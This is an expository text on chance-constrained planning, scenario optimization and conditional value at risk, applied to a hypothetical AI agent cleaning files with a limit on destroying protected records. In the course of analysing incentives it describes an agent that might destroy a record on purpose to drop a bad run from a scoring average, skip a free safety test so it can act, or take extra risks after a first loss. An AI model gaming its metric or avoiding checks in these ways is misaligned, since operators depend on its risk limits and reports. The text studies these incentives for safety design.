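The standard mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For the file-cleaning agent, a state could list the folders left to clean and the protected records that still exist.

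Let F be the set of states in which a protected record is gone, and T the horizon. In a joint chance-constrained Markov decision process, the task is to find the policy that solves:

maximize E[r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1)], subject to P(s_t is in F for some t ≤ T) ≤ ε.

Suppose the agent has two folders to clean. Careful cleaning saves 4 hours per folder and never destroys a protected record. Fast cleaning saves 10 hours per folder but has a 3% chance of destroying one, independently in each folder. The agent notices a loss as soon as it happens. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the limit ε be 5% for the whole run. Cleaning both folders fast would save 20 hours, but the risk of destroying at least one protected record would be 1 − 0.97² = 5.91%, which is over the limit.

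### Why the usual method fails

Without the limit, dynamic programming could solve this by working backwards. It finds the best action for the last folder in every state the agent could be in, then uses those answers to find the best action for the folder before it. This requires the best action at each point to depend only on the current state and the time left.

Under the limit, the agent's choice depends on more than the current state. If the agent cleaned the first folder carefully, it may clean the second one fast, because the plan's total risk is 3%. If it cleaned the first folder fast and nothing went wrong, always cleaning the second one fast as well would break the limit. The store is in the same state in both cases, with one folder left and every protected record intact, so the state doesn't show whether the agent has already taken the risk of cleaning fast.

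Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, show that adding a limit on a probability can make a plan inconsistent over time, meaning that a plan that was optimal at the start is no longer optimal when the planner solves the problem again halfway through. This happens because the limit applies to the whole distribution of states the agent might have reached, while the planner sees only the one it did reach.

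This matters for any agent that replans. If the file-cleaning agent replans before each folder with a new 5% limit, it always cleans fast, because the 3% risk for one folder is below the limit. Its total risk is 5.91% over two folders and 26% over ten, even though every decision respected the limit.

### Dividing the limit among the steps

The simplest remedy is to give each step its own allowance and make the allowances add up to ε. By Boole's inequality, the chance of a loss anywhere in the run is then at most ε. The time the agent saves depends on how ε is split. With 2.5% for each folder, fast cleaning would exceed the allowance for either one, and the agent saves only 8 hours. With 3% for the first and 2% for the second, it can clean the first folder fast and save 14 hours.

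Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation* (2008), search for a good split automatically. In their test problem, a moving object with an uncertain starting position has to stay between two bounds for ten steps, which makes 20 requirements under a joint limit of 5%. Each allowance sets the distance that the planned path must keep from a bound, and a smaller allowance means a larger distance. The algorithm starts with equal allowances of 0.25% and finds the path with the lowest objective value. Where the path stays farther from a bound than it has to, the algorithm takes back part of the unused allowance. It shares this among the places where the path runs right up to the required distance, then plans again. The objective value never rises from one round to the next, though Ono and Williams have no proof that it reaches the minimum.

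On 237 random problems, the resulting plans failed 3.78% of the time on average, fairly close to the 5% allowed. An older method with a much cruder bound produced plans that failed less than 0.001% of the time, but the quantity being minimized was almost four times as high. A method based on random sampling did about as well as the new algorithm on that quantity but took 212 seconds instead of a third of a second. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares the task to dividing up any other limited resource.

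Boole's inequality can still mislead a planner when one failure lasts for several steps. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) give a three-step example in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*. One policy has a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the first step and staying unsafe. The other has a 20% chance of becoming unsafe at the last step. Adding the risk at each step gives 30% for the first policy and 20% for the second, so a planner that minimizes the sum picks the second, even though it is twice as likely to fail.

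### Recording what has happened

Another remedy is to add the missing information to the state. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues add a binary variable that starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 at the first violation. Its final value, averaged over runs, is the probability of a run without violations. A limit on the whole history thus becomes a limit on the average of a variable in the final state, which is much easier to plan with.

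The extra entry can also hold the risk that the agent is still allowed to take. In Chow and Pavone (2015), *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, the planner chooses an action and a risk allowance for each possible next state. In the simplest version of their rule, the immediate risk plus the average of the new allowances must not exceed the current allowance. For the two folders, the agent starts with 5% and uses 3% on the first. It continues without a loss in 97% of cases, so its allowance for the second folder is 2%/0.97, or 2.06%. An agent that carries this number forward can replan after every folder without exceeding the original limit.

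If harm accumulates, for example when the limit concerns the total damage in a run, the agent has to track how much more damage it can do before it crosses the threshold. Lu and Yi record this amount, rounded so that errors fall on the safe side. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (Wang and Gros, 2022) also gives an exact method, but it records a whole function instead of a number, which makes the computation much harder.

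Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues point out that when a run has no fixed end, the probability of staying safe forever is zero under mild assumptions, so no policy can meet a joint limit below 100%. A limit over an endless run makes sense only if the agent can reduce its risk fast enough or reach a state where it can do no more harm. For problems where such policies exist, *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses an entry that equals 1 only at the first violation, as the planner for the drone and the ground vehicle does.

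All these methods need the transition probabilities, which the planner may have to estimate. For each combination of state and action, Lu and Yi collect samples and keep every distribution that is reasonably consistent with them. They compute the highest probability of a violation under any of these distributions. The same samples can be used to check every policy, including one that the planner picked after looking at the data. The amount of data needed grows with the number of combinations and with 1/ρ², where ρ is a safety margin below ε. If ε is 0.1%, ρ can be at most 0.1%, so 1/ρ² is at least a million. Lu and Yi assume that a planner can find the best certified policy, but don't show that it can do so in a reasonable time.

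### Putting a price on a loss

The yes-or-no entry records whether a loss has happened, but the agent still has to decide how much risk to take. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues handle this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty applied once if the run contains a violation. For any fixed penalty, dynamic programming works again. The planner then raises the penalty if the best policy is too risky and lowers it if the policy is safer than necessary. Each step halves the range that contains the right penalty.

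For the two folders, one starts with the second:

- If no loss has happened, fast cleaning is worth 10 − 0.03λ and careful cleaning is worth 4, so fast is better when λ is below 200 hours.
- If a loss has happened, the agent has already incurred the price, so fast cleaning is always better.

Working back to the first folder, we find that fast cleaning is better when λ is below about 206. When λ is below 200, the agent cleans both folders fast, saving 20 hours at a risk of 5.91%. Between 200 and 206, it cleans the first folder fast and the second carefully, unless it has already lost a record, in which case it cleans the second fast too. This saves 10 + 0.97 × 4 + 0.03 × 10 = 14.18 hours at a risk of 3%. Above 206, it cleans both carefully.

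No penalty on risk produces a risk of exactly 5%, but the agent can reach it by choosing between two policies at random at the start of the run. If it picks the 5.91% policy with probability 68.7% and the 3% policy otherwise, its overall risk is 5% and it saves 18.18 hours on average. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues prove that mixing two policies is always enough for a problem with one joint limit. Randomizing during the run works just as well. An agent with 2.06% risk left for the second folder can clean it fast with probability 2.06/3, which is the same 68.7%.

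| Method | Hours saved | True risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowances of 2.5% and 2.5% | 8 | 0% |
| Allowances of 3% and 2% | 14 | 3% |
| Allowances of 3% and 2%, second folder fast with probability 2/3 | 18 | 4.94% |
| Price and yes-or-no entry, no randomizing | 14.18 | 3% |
| Price and yes-or-no entry, random mix | 18.18 | 5% |

Randomizing makes a much bigger difference here than the choice between the two methods. Its drawback, as with plans A and B, is that most runs draw a policy whose risk is above the limit. A company that refuses to run such a policy has to settle for 14.18 hours.

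The exact method has a larger advantage when the limit is loose. In one simulation by Schmid and colleagues, a vehicle had to have at least a 60% probability of avoiding a region. Their policy scored 4,122 on the objective being minimized, compared with 5,822 for the best policy that relied on Boole's inequality. They note that the difference disappears as the achievable probability of safety approaches one. At an ε of 0.1%, dividing the limit among the steps should therefore sacrifice little performance, unless failures overlap heavily.

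### Nothing left to lose

Part of the exact method's advantage comes from behavior that few operators would want. Once the file-cleaning agent has destroyed a record, it cleans the second folder fast, because the limit applies to the chance of losing at least one record and a second loss doesn't increase that chance. Without randomizing, the exact method beats the allowances by 0.18 hours, all because of this behavior.

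The same thing happened in the simulations. With a required safety of 90%, the exact policy had a cost of 7,260 and the one based on Boole's inequality had a cost of 7,580. Schmid and colleagues explain that once the exact policy had entered the forbidden region, it drove on through, while the Boole policy left as fast as it could. In another simulation, the goal was to catch as many fish as possible in 100 steps while keeping the stock above a critical level with a probability of 75%. The exact policy caught 130 units and the Boole policy caught 122. When the stock was close to collapse, the exact policy tried to catch whatever remained. The Boole policy held back for longer, because it was penalized for every step below the critical level, and then deliberately crashed the stock near the end.

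A policy can also satisfy a limit on failures by making no attempt at the task in some runs. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, simulated a delivery robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles in at least 60% of runs, using as little energy as possible. In some runs, the standard optimal policy kept the robot near its starting point, which used almost no energy. In the others, the robot took a long, safe route. Using up the permitted failures by staying put took less energy than risking collisions on a shortcut.

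Schmid, Miller and colleagues' solution is to minimize the average cost of successful runs only, while letting the planner also leave out high-cost successful runs, provided that the runs it keeps still make up the required 60%. If only failed runs were left out, an agent whose run was going badly could improve its score by failing on purpose. For example, a file-cleaning agent that had fallen behind could destroy a record so that its slow run dropped out of the average. Because the planner can leave out high-cost successes anyway, the agent gains nothing by turning one into a failure.

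Under some conditions, such as continuous costs and the existence of at least one policy that meets the limit, this problem provably has an optimal policy that needs only the current state and the cost so far. If a planner divides a continuous space into a grid of cells, the true probability of success can fall short of the computed one by at most an amount proportional to the cell size. The planner can make up for this by aiming for a slightly higher probability.

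In four simulated environments, the new policies reduced the cost of successful runs, though by very different amounts. The figures are average costs over 1,000 simulated runs of each policy.

| Environment | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, new | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple obstacle | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 |
| Obstacle with a narrow gap | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 |
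| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Scattered balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 |

The higher cost of failed runs shows that the robot was now trying to deliver in those runs too. Averaged over all runs, the new policies cost more, so they suit cases where the cost of a failed run hardly matters, such as the fuel burned by an airliner that crashes. A run also stops counting after its first failure, so the agent has no reason to prevent a second. For the file store, the operator would have to stop the run at the first loss or set a separate limit on further losses.

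These methods are still far from being able to plan for a language-model agent. The robot's state was only a position on a flat surface plus the cost so far, yet planning required about 560,000 grid cells and 80 to 110 seconds of computing for each price. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state, and a file store has thousands of them. Schmid, Miller and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which learns from simulated runs and needs no grid. It took between 91 and 132 minutes, and its successful runs had higher costs in three of the four environments. A language-model agent can more easily use the bookkeeping, because software around it can record the remaining allowance and whether a loss has occurred.

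### Spending the whole limit

If taking more risk increases reward, an optimizing agent will take all the risk it is allowed, so the best policy for the two folders has a risk of exactly 5%. There, λ is 200 hours, which means that each extra percentage point of permitted risk would save another two hours. Whoever set the limit should see λ, because if the company would give up 1,000 hours of work to avoid losing a record, the agent is taking risks that the company would reject, even though it meets the limit.

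Better planning can therefore make an agent more dangerous. When Ono and Williams replaced the crude bound with a careful allocation, they cut the cost by about three quarters, but the average failure rate rose from under 0.001% to 3.78%. Both methods stayed within the 5% limit. An operator used to the first method's safety record would have been relying on a margin that nobody had asked for and that the upgrade removed. To keep such a margin, the operator has to lower ε or add a penalty for risk below the limit.

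### Preferring not to know

As with the scan for faulty indexes, an agent may do better not to test for danger if the limit applies again after each result. Suppose emptying the recycle folder in the file store earns a reward of 1 and has a 4% chance of causing harm, and ε is 5%. A free test, such as checking the backup log, would show that the risk is 40% in one case in ten and zero in the rest.

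If the risk must stay below 5% after every result, an agent that tests has to refrain from acting in one out of ten cases, which reduces its expected reward from 1 to 0.9. If it doesn't test, the risk is 4% as far as it knows, so it may act every time. An agent that can choose will therefore skip the test, even though testing would have prevented all the harm.

In Blau's example, from *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, partial and perfect information both had negative value, and perfect information was worth less. The same ordering appears with a weaker test that finds a 40% risk in one case in 100 and leaves the others at about 3.6%. The agent then loses 0.01 by testing. Perfect information would tell it which 4% of actions will cause harm, and it would lose 0.04 by avoiding them.

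Replacing the limit with a penalty changes the value of the test. If the penalty for harm is 10, acting without the test is worth 1 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.6, and testing first is worth 0.9. The test is therefore worth 0.3 under the penalty, but −0.1 under the 5% limit, even though the agent would act under either one if no test were available. Hogan, Morris and Thompson addressed this kind of difference in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* by separating mathematical from economic equivalence, since two models can have the same solution but give different values to other things, such as information.

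Defenders of chance constraints tried to remove the anomaly. In 1985, Jagannathan replaced the constraint with a utility function, under which information never has negative value. *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming"* (1987) argued that this produces a different problem, so Blau's example still stands. That seems right, because the penalty of 10 removes the anomaly only by counting harm even when its probability is below the limit, which a chance constraint doesn't do.

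Several changes to the constraint take away the reason to avoid the test, and each has a cost.

| Rule | What the agent does | Expected reward | Chance of harm | Highest risk it knowingly takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% after every result, testing optional | Skips the test and acts | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 5% for the whole policy | Acts whatever a test shows | 1 | 4% | 40% |
| 5% after every result, testing compulsory | Acts in nine cases out of ten | 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
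| 5% for the whole policy, plus a penalty of 10 | Tests, then acts in nine cases out of ten | 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

A single limit on the whole policy removes the incentive to skip the test, because the agent can ignore the result and act even when it knows the risk is 40%. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that prepare for the worst of several probability distributions, finding that free information can harm them only if they cannot ignore it. A tighter limit makes the test valuable. If ε were 2%, an agent without the test could act only half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5. With the test, it could act in all the harmless cases and half the dangerous ones, raising the expected reward to 0.95. But it would still knowingly take a 40% risk in one run out of 20. Adding a cap on the risk after each result would prevent that, but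 in the original example any cap from 4% up to just under 40% gives the agent a reason to skip the test again.

Compulsory testing works if the operator knows which tests matter. For the file store, the operator could have software check the backup log before every deletion and pass the result to the agent. Compulsory testing doesn't help with tests that nobody thought of, and an agent that looks for information on its own has many opportunities to skip a test.

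A penalty also encourages those checks, because it gives the agent a reason to look for any information that could prevent harm. The operator still has to choose the size of the penalty, which was the main objection to penalties. But that choice is easier when the penalty is used alongside the limit rather than in place of it, and in this example any value above 2.5 is enough.

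## Choosing a policy from sampled scenarios

The planning methods above need the probability of every transition, which nobody knows for a real file store. A company is more likely to have sample cases, such as backup copies of stores the agent might have had to clean. In *Uncertain convex programs*, Calafiore and Campi (2004) introduced what became known as the scenario approach, which uses such cases directly. The operator draws N scenarios independently and finds the policy that earns the most reward while avoiding the forbidden event in all of them. A theorem then bounds the probability that this policy will fail in a new scenario.

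A scenario must include everything uncertain about a run. For the file store, that means a copy of the store and, if the agent makes random choices, the random numbers it uses. The operator must also be able to replay the scenario with any candidate policy, so a log of what an earlier agent did is not enough. Because a scenario covers a whole run, a failure at any step counts as a failure of the scenario, and the operator can apply the bound to a joint constraint without dividing ε among the steps.

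Suppose the agent deletes every file that nobody has opened for x days. A lower x saves more hours, but a low x would destroy protected records that lack the label that would stop the agent. The operator finds the longest time that any unlabeled protected record has gone unopened in each of N stores, then sets x just above the largest of these N times. The rule fails in a new store only if an unlabeled protected record there has gone unopened for longer than any in the N stores.

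The rule's failure probability is above ε only if all N sampled stores fell below the age that only a share ε of all stores would exceed. The chance of that is (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.1%, 13,809 stores are enough to keep this chance below δ = one in a million. The operator doesn't need to know how the ages are distributed.

### Why the number of settings matters

Most policies have more than one setting. Let d be the number of settings, each a real number, and let V be the probability that the chosen policy fails in a new scenario. The problem is convex if averaging two choices of settings never gives less than the average of their rewards, and if the average of two choices that are safe in a scenario is also safe in it. For convex problems, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008), proved that

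P(V > ε) ≤ the sum, for i from 0 to d − 1, of C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i).

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from N. The probability on the left is over the random draw of the scenarios, so an operator who wants confidence parameter δ chooses N large enough that the sum is at most δ. The sum equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. With d = 1 it is (1 − ε)^N, as in the age rule.

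The number d appears because a convex problem has at most d support constraints, however many scenarios the operator draws. A support constraint is a scenario whose removal would change the chosen policy. In the age rule, the only one is the store with the longest-unopened record. With two settings, the best safe choice typically lies at a corner where the limits from two scenarios meet, and removing any other scenario does not change that choice.

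To see why the distribution doesn't matter, suppose we draw N + 1 scenarios and set the last one aside. The policy chosen from the first N fails in the last scenario only if that scenario is a support constraint for the full set. At most d of the N + 1 scenarios are support constraints, and each scenario is equally likely to have been drawn last. The failure probability therefore averages at most d/(N + 1) for any distribution.

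Campi and Garatti extend this from the average of V to its whole distribution. When a problem always has exactly d support constraints, a similar count must hold for every sample size, and they show that only one distribution satisfies all these equations. The bound is exact for such problems, so nobody can improve it without knowing more about the problem.

### How many scenarios are enough

Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, give a simpler condition that is sufficient for the theorem:

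N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d).

For ε = 1%, δ = one in a million and d = 10, this is 200 × (13.82 + 10), or 4,764 scenarios.

| ε | δ | d | Sufficient N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 10 | 4,764 |
| 1% | 1 in a trillion | 10 | 7,527 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 100 | 22,764 |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million | 10 | 47,632 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 10 | about 48 million |

As in Baheri and Wei's formula, δ can be made much smaller with relatively few extra scenarios; making it a million times smaller takes only 58% more. Campi and colleagues therefore set δ to one in ten billion in an example with three settings, which took 5,206 scenarios. They treat the remaining chance of an unrepresentative draw as zero in practice. Reducing ε by the same factor would take far more scenarios, because N grows in proportion to 1/ε.

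The simple condition also requires more scenarios than the theorem does. For ε = 1%, δ = one in 100,000 and d = 10, it gives 4,303 scenarios, while solving the theorem's inequality directly gives 2,942.

Testing a policy against a limit of one in a million is feasible in simulation. If each run takes one minute, 1,000 machines could evaluate one policy on 48 million scenarios in 33 days, although a search for the best policy would need many such evaluations. But no company has 48 million independent copies of real file stores, so nearly all the scenarios would have to come from a simulator.

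### Discarding scenarios to gain reward

A policy that must succeed in every sampled scenario is often more cautious than the limit requires. With 13,809 stores, the age rule fails on average in one of every 13,810 new stores (0.007%), about a fourteenth of the permitted 0.1%. A single sampled store with a record that nobody has opened for ten years would stop the agent from deleting any record opened more recently, in any store.

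Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, let the operator drop k scenarios, chosen by any rule, as long as the final policy fails in all the dropped ones. The guarantee holds if

C(k + d − 1, k) × the sum, for i from 0 to k + d − 1, of C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ.

For the age rule, the first factor is 1. If we drop the ten worst stores and keep ε at 0.1% and δ at one in a million, we need about 34,500 stores instead of 13,809.

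If N is fixed, each discard raises ε. Campi and Garatti drew 2,000 points on a plane and looked for the narrowest strip around a cubic curve that contained them all, a problem with five settings. They then dropped up to 90 points, always choosing those whose removal narrowed the strip. The forbidden event is a new point falling outside the strip.

| Points dropped | Width of the strip | Certified ε |
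| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.08 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 4.32 | 3.1% |
| 50 | 2.84 | 6.8% |
| 90 | 2.06 | 9.7% |

Discarding the first ten scenarios narrowed the strip by 29%, much more than discarding any later ten. Campi and Garatti tried ten values of k with δ = one in ten billion for each, so the probability that any of the ten certificates fails is at most one in a billion. The operator can therefore look at the whole table before choosing a row.

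When the scenarios are real stores, an operator who discards k scenarios knowingly selects a policy that would destroy a record in each of those k stores, all of which may belong to the same customer.

### Bounds computed after the policy is known

Many problems have far fewer support constraints than settings. *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2016) makes the bound depend on the number of support constraints the operator finds. As an example, Campi and Garatti drew 1,000 points in 100 dimensions and computed the smallest sphere that contained them all. The sphere has 101 settings, 100 for its center and one for its radius. With δ at one in a million, the original theorem gives an upper bound of 15.17% on the probability that a new point falls outside the sphere. The sphere had 28 support constraints, which lowers the bound to 6.71%, compared with a true probability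 of 3.67%.

The original theorem holds with 28 in place of d, which gives 5.97%, only if one knows before drawing the sample that there will never be more than 28 support constraints. The guarantee is slightly weaker for a problem that could have had 101 support constraints but happened to have 28.

The drawback is that the operator can't work out in advance how many scenarios to draw. The learning-based controller in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) therefore draws scenarios, solves the problem, counts the support constraints and draws fresh scenarios if the bound is still too high. Counting takes fairly little computation in convex problems, because only scenarios that the policy only just satisfies can be support constraints, and one can test these by removing them one at a time. For harder problems, *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive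 Scenario Design* (2025) reports that the computation required typically grows exponentially with N.

*Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox for convex problems, calculates both upper and lower bounds on the failure probability. A high lower bound would mean that the policy is risky. In degenerate problems, where the support constraints alone don't reproduce the solution, only the upper bound is reliable, but that is the one needed to check a safety limit.

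### Problems that are not convex

Suppose the file-cleaning agent runs two checks before each deletion, with strictness x and y, and each unit of strictness costs an hour of work. Every scenario contains one fatal deletion, which either check can stop if it is strict enough:

| Scenario | Safe if |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | x ≥ 1 or y ≥ 5 |
| 2 | x ≥ 2 or y ≥ 4 |
| 3 | x ≥ 3 or y ≥ 3 |
| 4 | x ≥ 4 or y ≥ 2 |
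| 5 | x ≥ 5 or y ≥ 1 |

The safe choice that takes the least time, for example x = 2 and y = 3, takes five hours. If the operator removes any one scenario, the minimum drops to four hours. All five scenarios are therefore support constraints, although the policy has only two settings, and a longer list of the same kind would have more. This happens because each scenario needs only one of the two checks to be strict enough. If each needed both, the problem would be convex, and only the scenarios requiring the highest x and the highest y would matter.

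So the original theorem fails here, but a bound computed afterwards is still possible. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, prove one with a short argument. Suppose that k of the N scenarios are enough to reproduce the chosen policy. The other N − k then serve as a test. A policy that fails with probability above ε passes them all with probability less than (1 − ε)^(N−k). Since the operator doesn't know in advance which k scenarios will matter, the union bound multiplies this by C(N, k), the number of ways to choose them. Sharing δ equally among the N possible values of k below N gives the equation for ε:

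C(N, k)(1 − ε)^(N−k) = δ/N.

With 1,000 scenarios and δ at one in a million, the bound is 5.4% for a policy that depends on six of the scenarios and 7.7% for one that depends on eleven. The bound holds for any fixed procedure that always returns a policy that is safe in all the scenarios it receives, even if that policy isn't optimal. To find a small set of scenarios that reproduces the policy, the operator can remove scenarios one by one and solve the problem again each time, for a total of N times. If the operator doesn't find the smallest set, the bound is weaker but still valid.

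Later work extends some guarantees for convex problems to non-convex ones. Garatti's *Non-convex scenario optimization* shows that the main wait-and-judge results also hold without convexity. Gallo, Falsone and colleagues (2026) recover guarantees that an operator can compute before solving the problem, for non-convex problems in which the uncertainty enters the constraints only as an added term that doesn't depend on the decision.

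### Policies with billions of parameters

If every parameter of a language model counted as a setting, a model with a billion parameters would need about 200 billion scenarios at ε = 1%. Even that figure would be meaningless, because training a neural network is not a convex problem.

One solution is to keep the model fixed and choose only a few safety settings around it, such as the age x or the strictness of a check. The model's parameters don't count toward d if they were fixed before the operator drew the scenarios. If there is only one setting, the operator just has to confirm that a stricter value is never less safe, but with several, the operator has to verify convexity, which even the two simple checks above lacked. The guarantee covers only what those settings can prevent. If the model overwrites records instead of deleting them, changing x may not help, in which case no value of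 x will be safe in all the scenarios.

To certify a policy whose parameters do change, one can train it in a way that uses few of the scenarios. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe a procedure that works with any training method:

1. Start with a policy and an empty training set.
2. Run the policy on every case outside the training set.
3. If it fails in any of them, add the worst failure to the training set, retrain and return to step 2.
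4. When it succeeds in all of them, stop and count the cases in the training set.

The bound on the failure probability depends on this count, the total number of cases and δ, but not on the number of parameters. Because the procedure always picks the worst failure, removing some of the cases it left out would not change the training set it picks. This property, called preference, allows a tighter bound than the general argument for non-convex problems.

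Paccagnan and colleagues compared Pick-to-Learn with several alternatives. They used 50 simulated flights and δ = 0.8% to choose a policy for a drone that had to reach a target in gusty wind without entering unsafe areas. Pick-to-Learn certified an average success rate above 64%, compared with 38% for a method that builds a set of models likely to contain the true one and plans for the worst of them. On a simple one-variable control problem with 128 cases, Pick-to-Learn's average bound on the failure rate was 29.4%, and the true failure rate was 16.4%. The corresponding figures for PAC-Bayes, which penalizes policies for departing from a distribution chosen in advance, were 35.3% and 17.9%.

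The task was to draw a region that would contain the final state of an oscillator. With 2,000 cases and δ = 1%, the bound on the chance that the state would fall outside the region averaged 3.4%. At about the same certified risk, the region was more than 10% smaller than those from methods that hold back some data for calibration or testing.

These risks are much higher than an operator would accept for destroying records, and the policies were small controllers. The most complex was a neural network that steered two robots. Suppose a company fine-tunes a file-cleaning agent and the procedure stops with 50 cases in the training set. Under the formula, the company would need about 100,000 cases in total to certify a stricter limit of ε = 0.1% with δ at one in a million. It would need about 16,600 if the starting policy succeeded in every case, because the training set would stay empty.

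A better proof won't reduce these numbers much. In *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) construct an example in which the probability of a false certificate comes arbitrarily close to δ, so no better bound can hold for every procedure with the preference property. Tighter bounds require extra information. *Improved Compression Bounds for Scenario Decision Making* (2025), for example, gives them when the operator knows beforehand that the policy will never depend on more than a certain number of scenarios.

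The simplest alternative is to train on some scenarios and hold out others for testing. This works for a policy of any size and needs no theory of support constraints, but the test data can't improve the policy. Pick-to-Learn avoids this limitation by retraining repeatedly. Paccagnan and colleagues reduce the retraining by starting from the previous policy and adding several cases at a time. For a large language model, retraining and rerunning the agent on every remaining case would still take a lot of compute, so held-out scenarios are probably the better choice unless data are very scarce.

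### How certificates become false

All these bounds assume that the scenarios are independent draws from the distribution the agent will face. Suppose the operator sets the age x from 5,000 stores, but these come from 50 companies with 100 copies of the same archive each. At ε = 1%, the operator would calculate the chance of a false certificate as 0.99^5,000, which is practically zero. But only 50 of the draws are independent, so the real chance is 0.99^50, or 61%.

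To detect this, the operator can leave out one company at a time, choose x from the rest and test it on that company's stores. Here x would fail for one company in 50, or 2% of stores, which is twice the certified limit. The drone experiment avoids the problem by counting each flight, with its 64 gusts, as one case, so dependence between gusts within a flight doesn't affect the certificate.

Reusing scenarios after tuning also weakens a guarantee. Paccagnan and colleagues say that a user who tries several training methods on the same data must multiply δ by the number of attempts. If the list of methods is fixed in advance, correcting for this takes relatively few extra scenarios. Under the simple condition for N, trying 1,000 configurations with a total δ of one in a million takes 6,145 scenarios, compared with 4,764 for a single configuration.

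Multiplying is not enough if a developer reads the failed scenarios and writes new instructions for the agent to fix them. The new instructions depend on the data, and nobody can count all the instructions the developer might have written after seeing different failures. In the extreme case, the instructions could list the right action for every sampled store and be useless in any other. The developer can correct for this by testing the policy on fresh scenarios drawn after the last change. If the policy fails much more often on the fresh scenarios than on the old ones, the developer has fitted it to the old ones.

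A language model may even have seen the scenarios during its original training, for example if they came from a public collection. Paccagnan and colleagues don't count the cases they used to build the starting policy in the total for their bound. A company that doesn't know what its model was trained on can't tell which scenarios to exclude, so it needs scenarios created after the training ended.

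Finally, a simulator may never produce the rare case that matters. If one real store in 100 has a faulty index and the simulator never creates one, drawing more scenarios only gives a more precise guarantee for stores with working indexes. The omission can also improve the bound. In the example with 1,000 scenarios, the non-convex bound falls from 5.4% to 2.1% if no scenario affects the policy. This could mean the task is safe or the simulator left out every dangerous case. An operator who gets this result should check whether the simulator can reproduce known accidents.

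Developers can require the policy to handle accident scenarios they write by hand as well as the sampled ones. The guarantee still holds if they write them before drawing the samples, but these scenarios don't count toward the sample size N because they don't come from the distribution the agent will face.

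## Replacing the probability limit with conditional value at risk

The scenario bounds certify a policy, but they don't give a training program a way to make it safer. Large models learn by gradient descent, in which a program calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect a score, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score. A count of failures is nearly useless as that score. If the file-cleaning agent loses a record in 12 of 1,000 sampled stores, a tiny change to its parameters will almost always leave the count at 12, so the gradient is zero. At the occasional points where the count jumps to 11 or 13, the gradient is undefined.

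An agent that picks its actions at random is a partial exception. Its probability of failure changes smoothly with its parameters, so a program can estimate the slope from the runs that failed. But at a failure rate of 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 runs contains about one failure, and counting only failures makes the other 999 look equally safe, even if fifty of them came within minutes of losing a record.

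A probability limit can also split the permitted settings into separate regions. Suppose the agent waits x days after a backup before it deletes anything. In 0.6% of stores, the backup expires after three days, so a longer wait loses a record. In another 0.6%, employees need seven days to report a wrongly marked file, so a shorter wait loses a record. With ε at 1%, waiting two days or eight days is allowed (0.6% risk each), but waiting five days fails in both groups (1.2% risk). The problem is therefore not convex, and a program that starts at two days and adjusts x in small steps can't reach eight without breaking the limit.

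Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, write that efficiently solving a problem with a chance constraint (a limit ε on the probability of a bad outcome) requires both a convex set of permitted choices and a fast way to calculate the probability, which are rarely available together. They propose replacing the chance constraint with a convex condition that is easier to check and at least as strict. The least strict condition of this type limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst ε share of cases.

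### Value at risk and CVaR

Let Z be the excess loss, the amount by which a run's loss exceeds the operator's limit. Z is positive if the forbidden event happens and negative if the run stays below the limit. For a joint constraint, Z is the largest excess at any step of the run.

Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest number v for which P(Z > v) ≤ ε. The chance constraint P(Z > 0) ≤ ε is therefore the same as VaR ≤ 0. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of Z over the worst ε share of runs. Since an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it, CVaR is never below VaR. So if CVaR is at most zero, VaR is too, and the chance constraint holds.

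To calculate CVaR from this definition, one would first have to find where the worst ε share begins. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that does both at once:

CVaR = the minimum over all numbers a of: a + (1/ε) E[max(Z − a, 0)].

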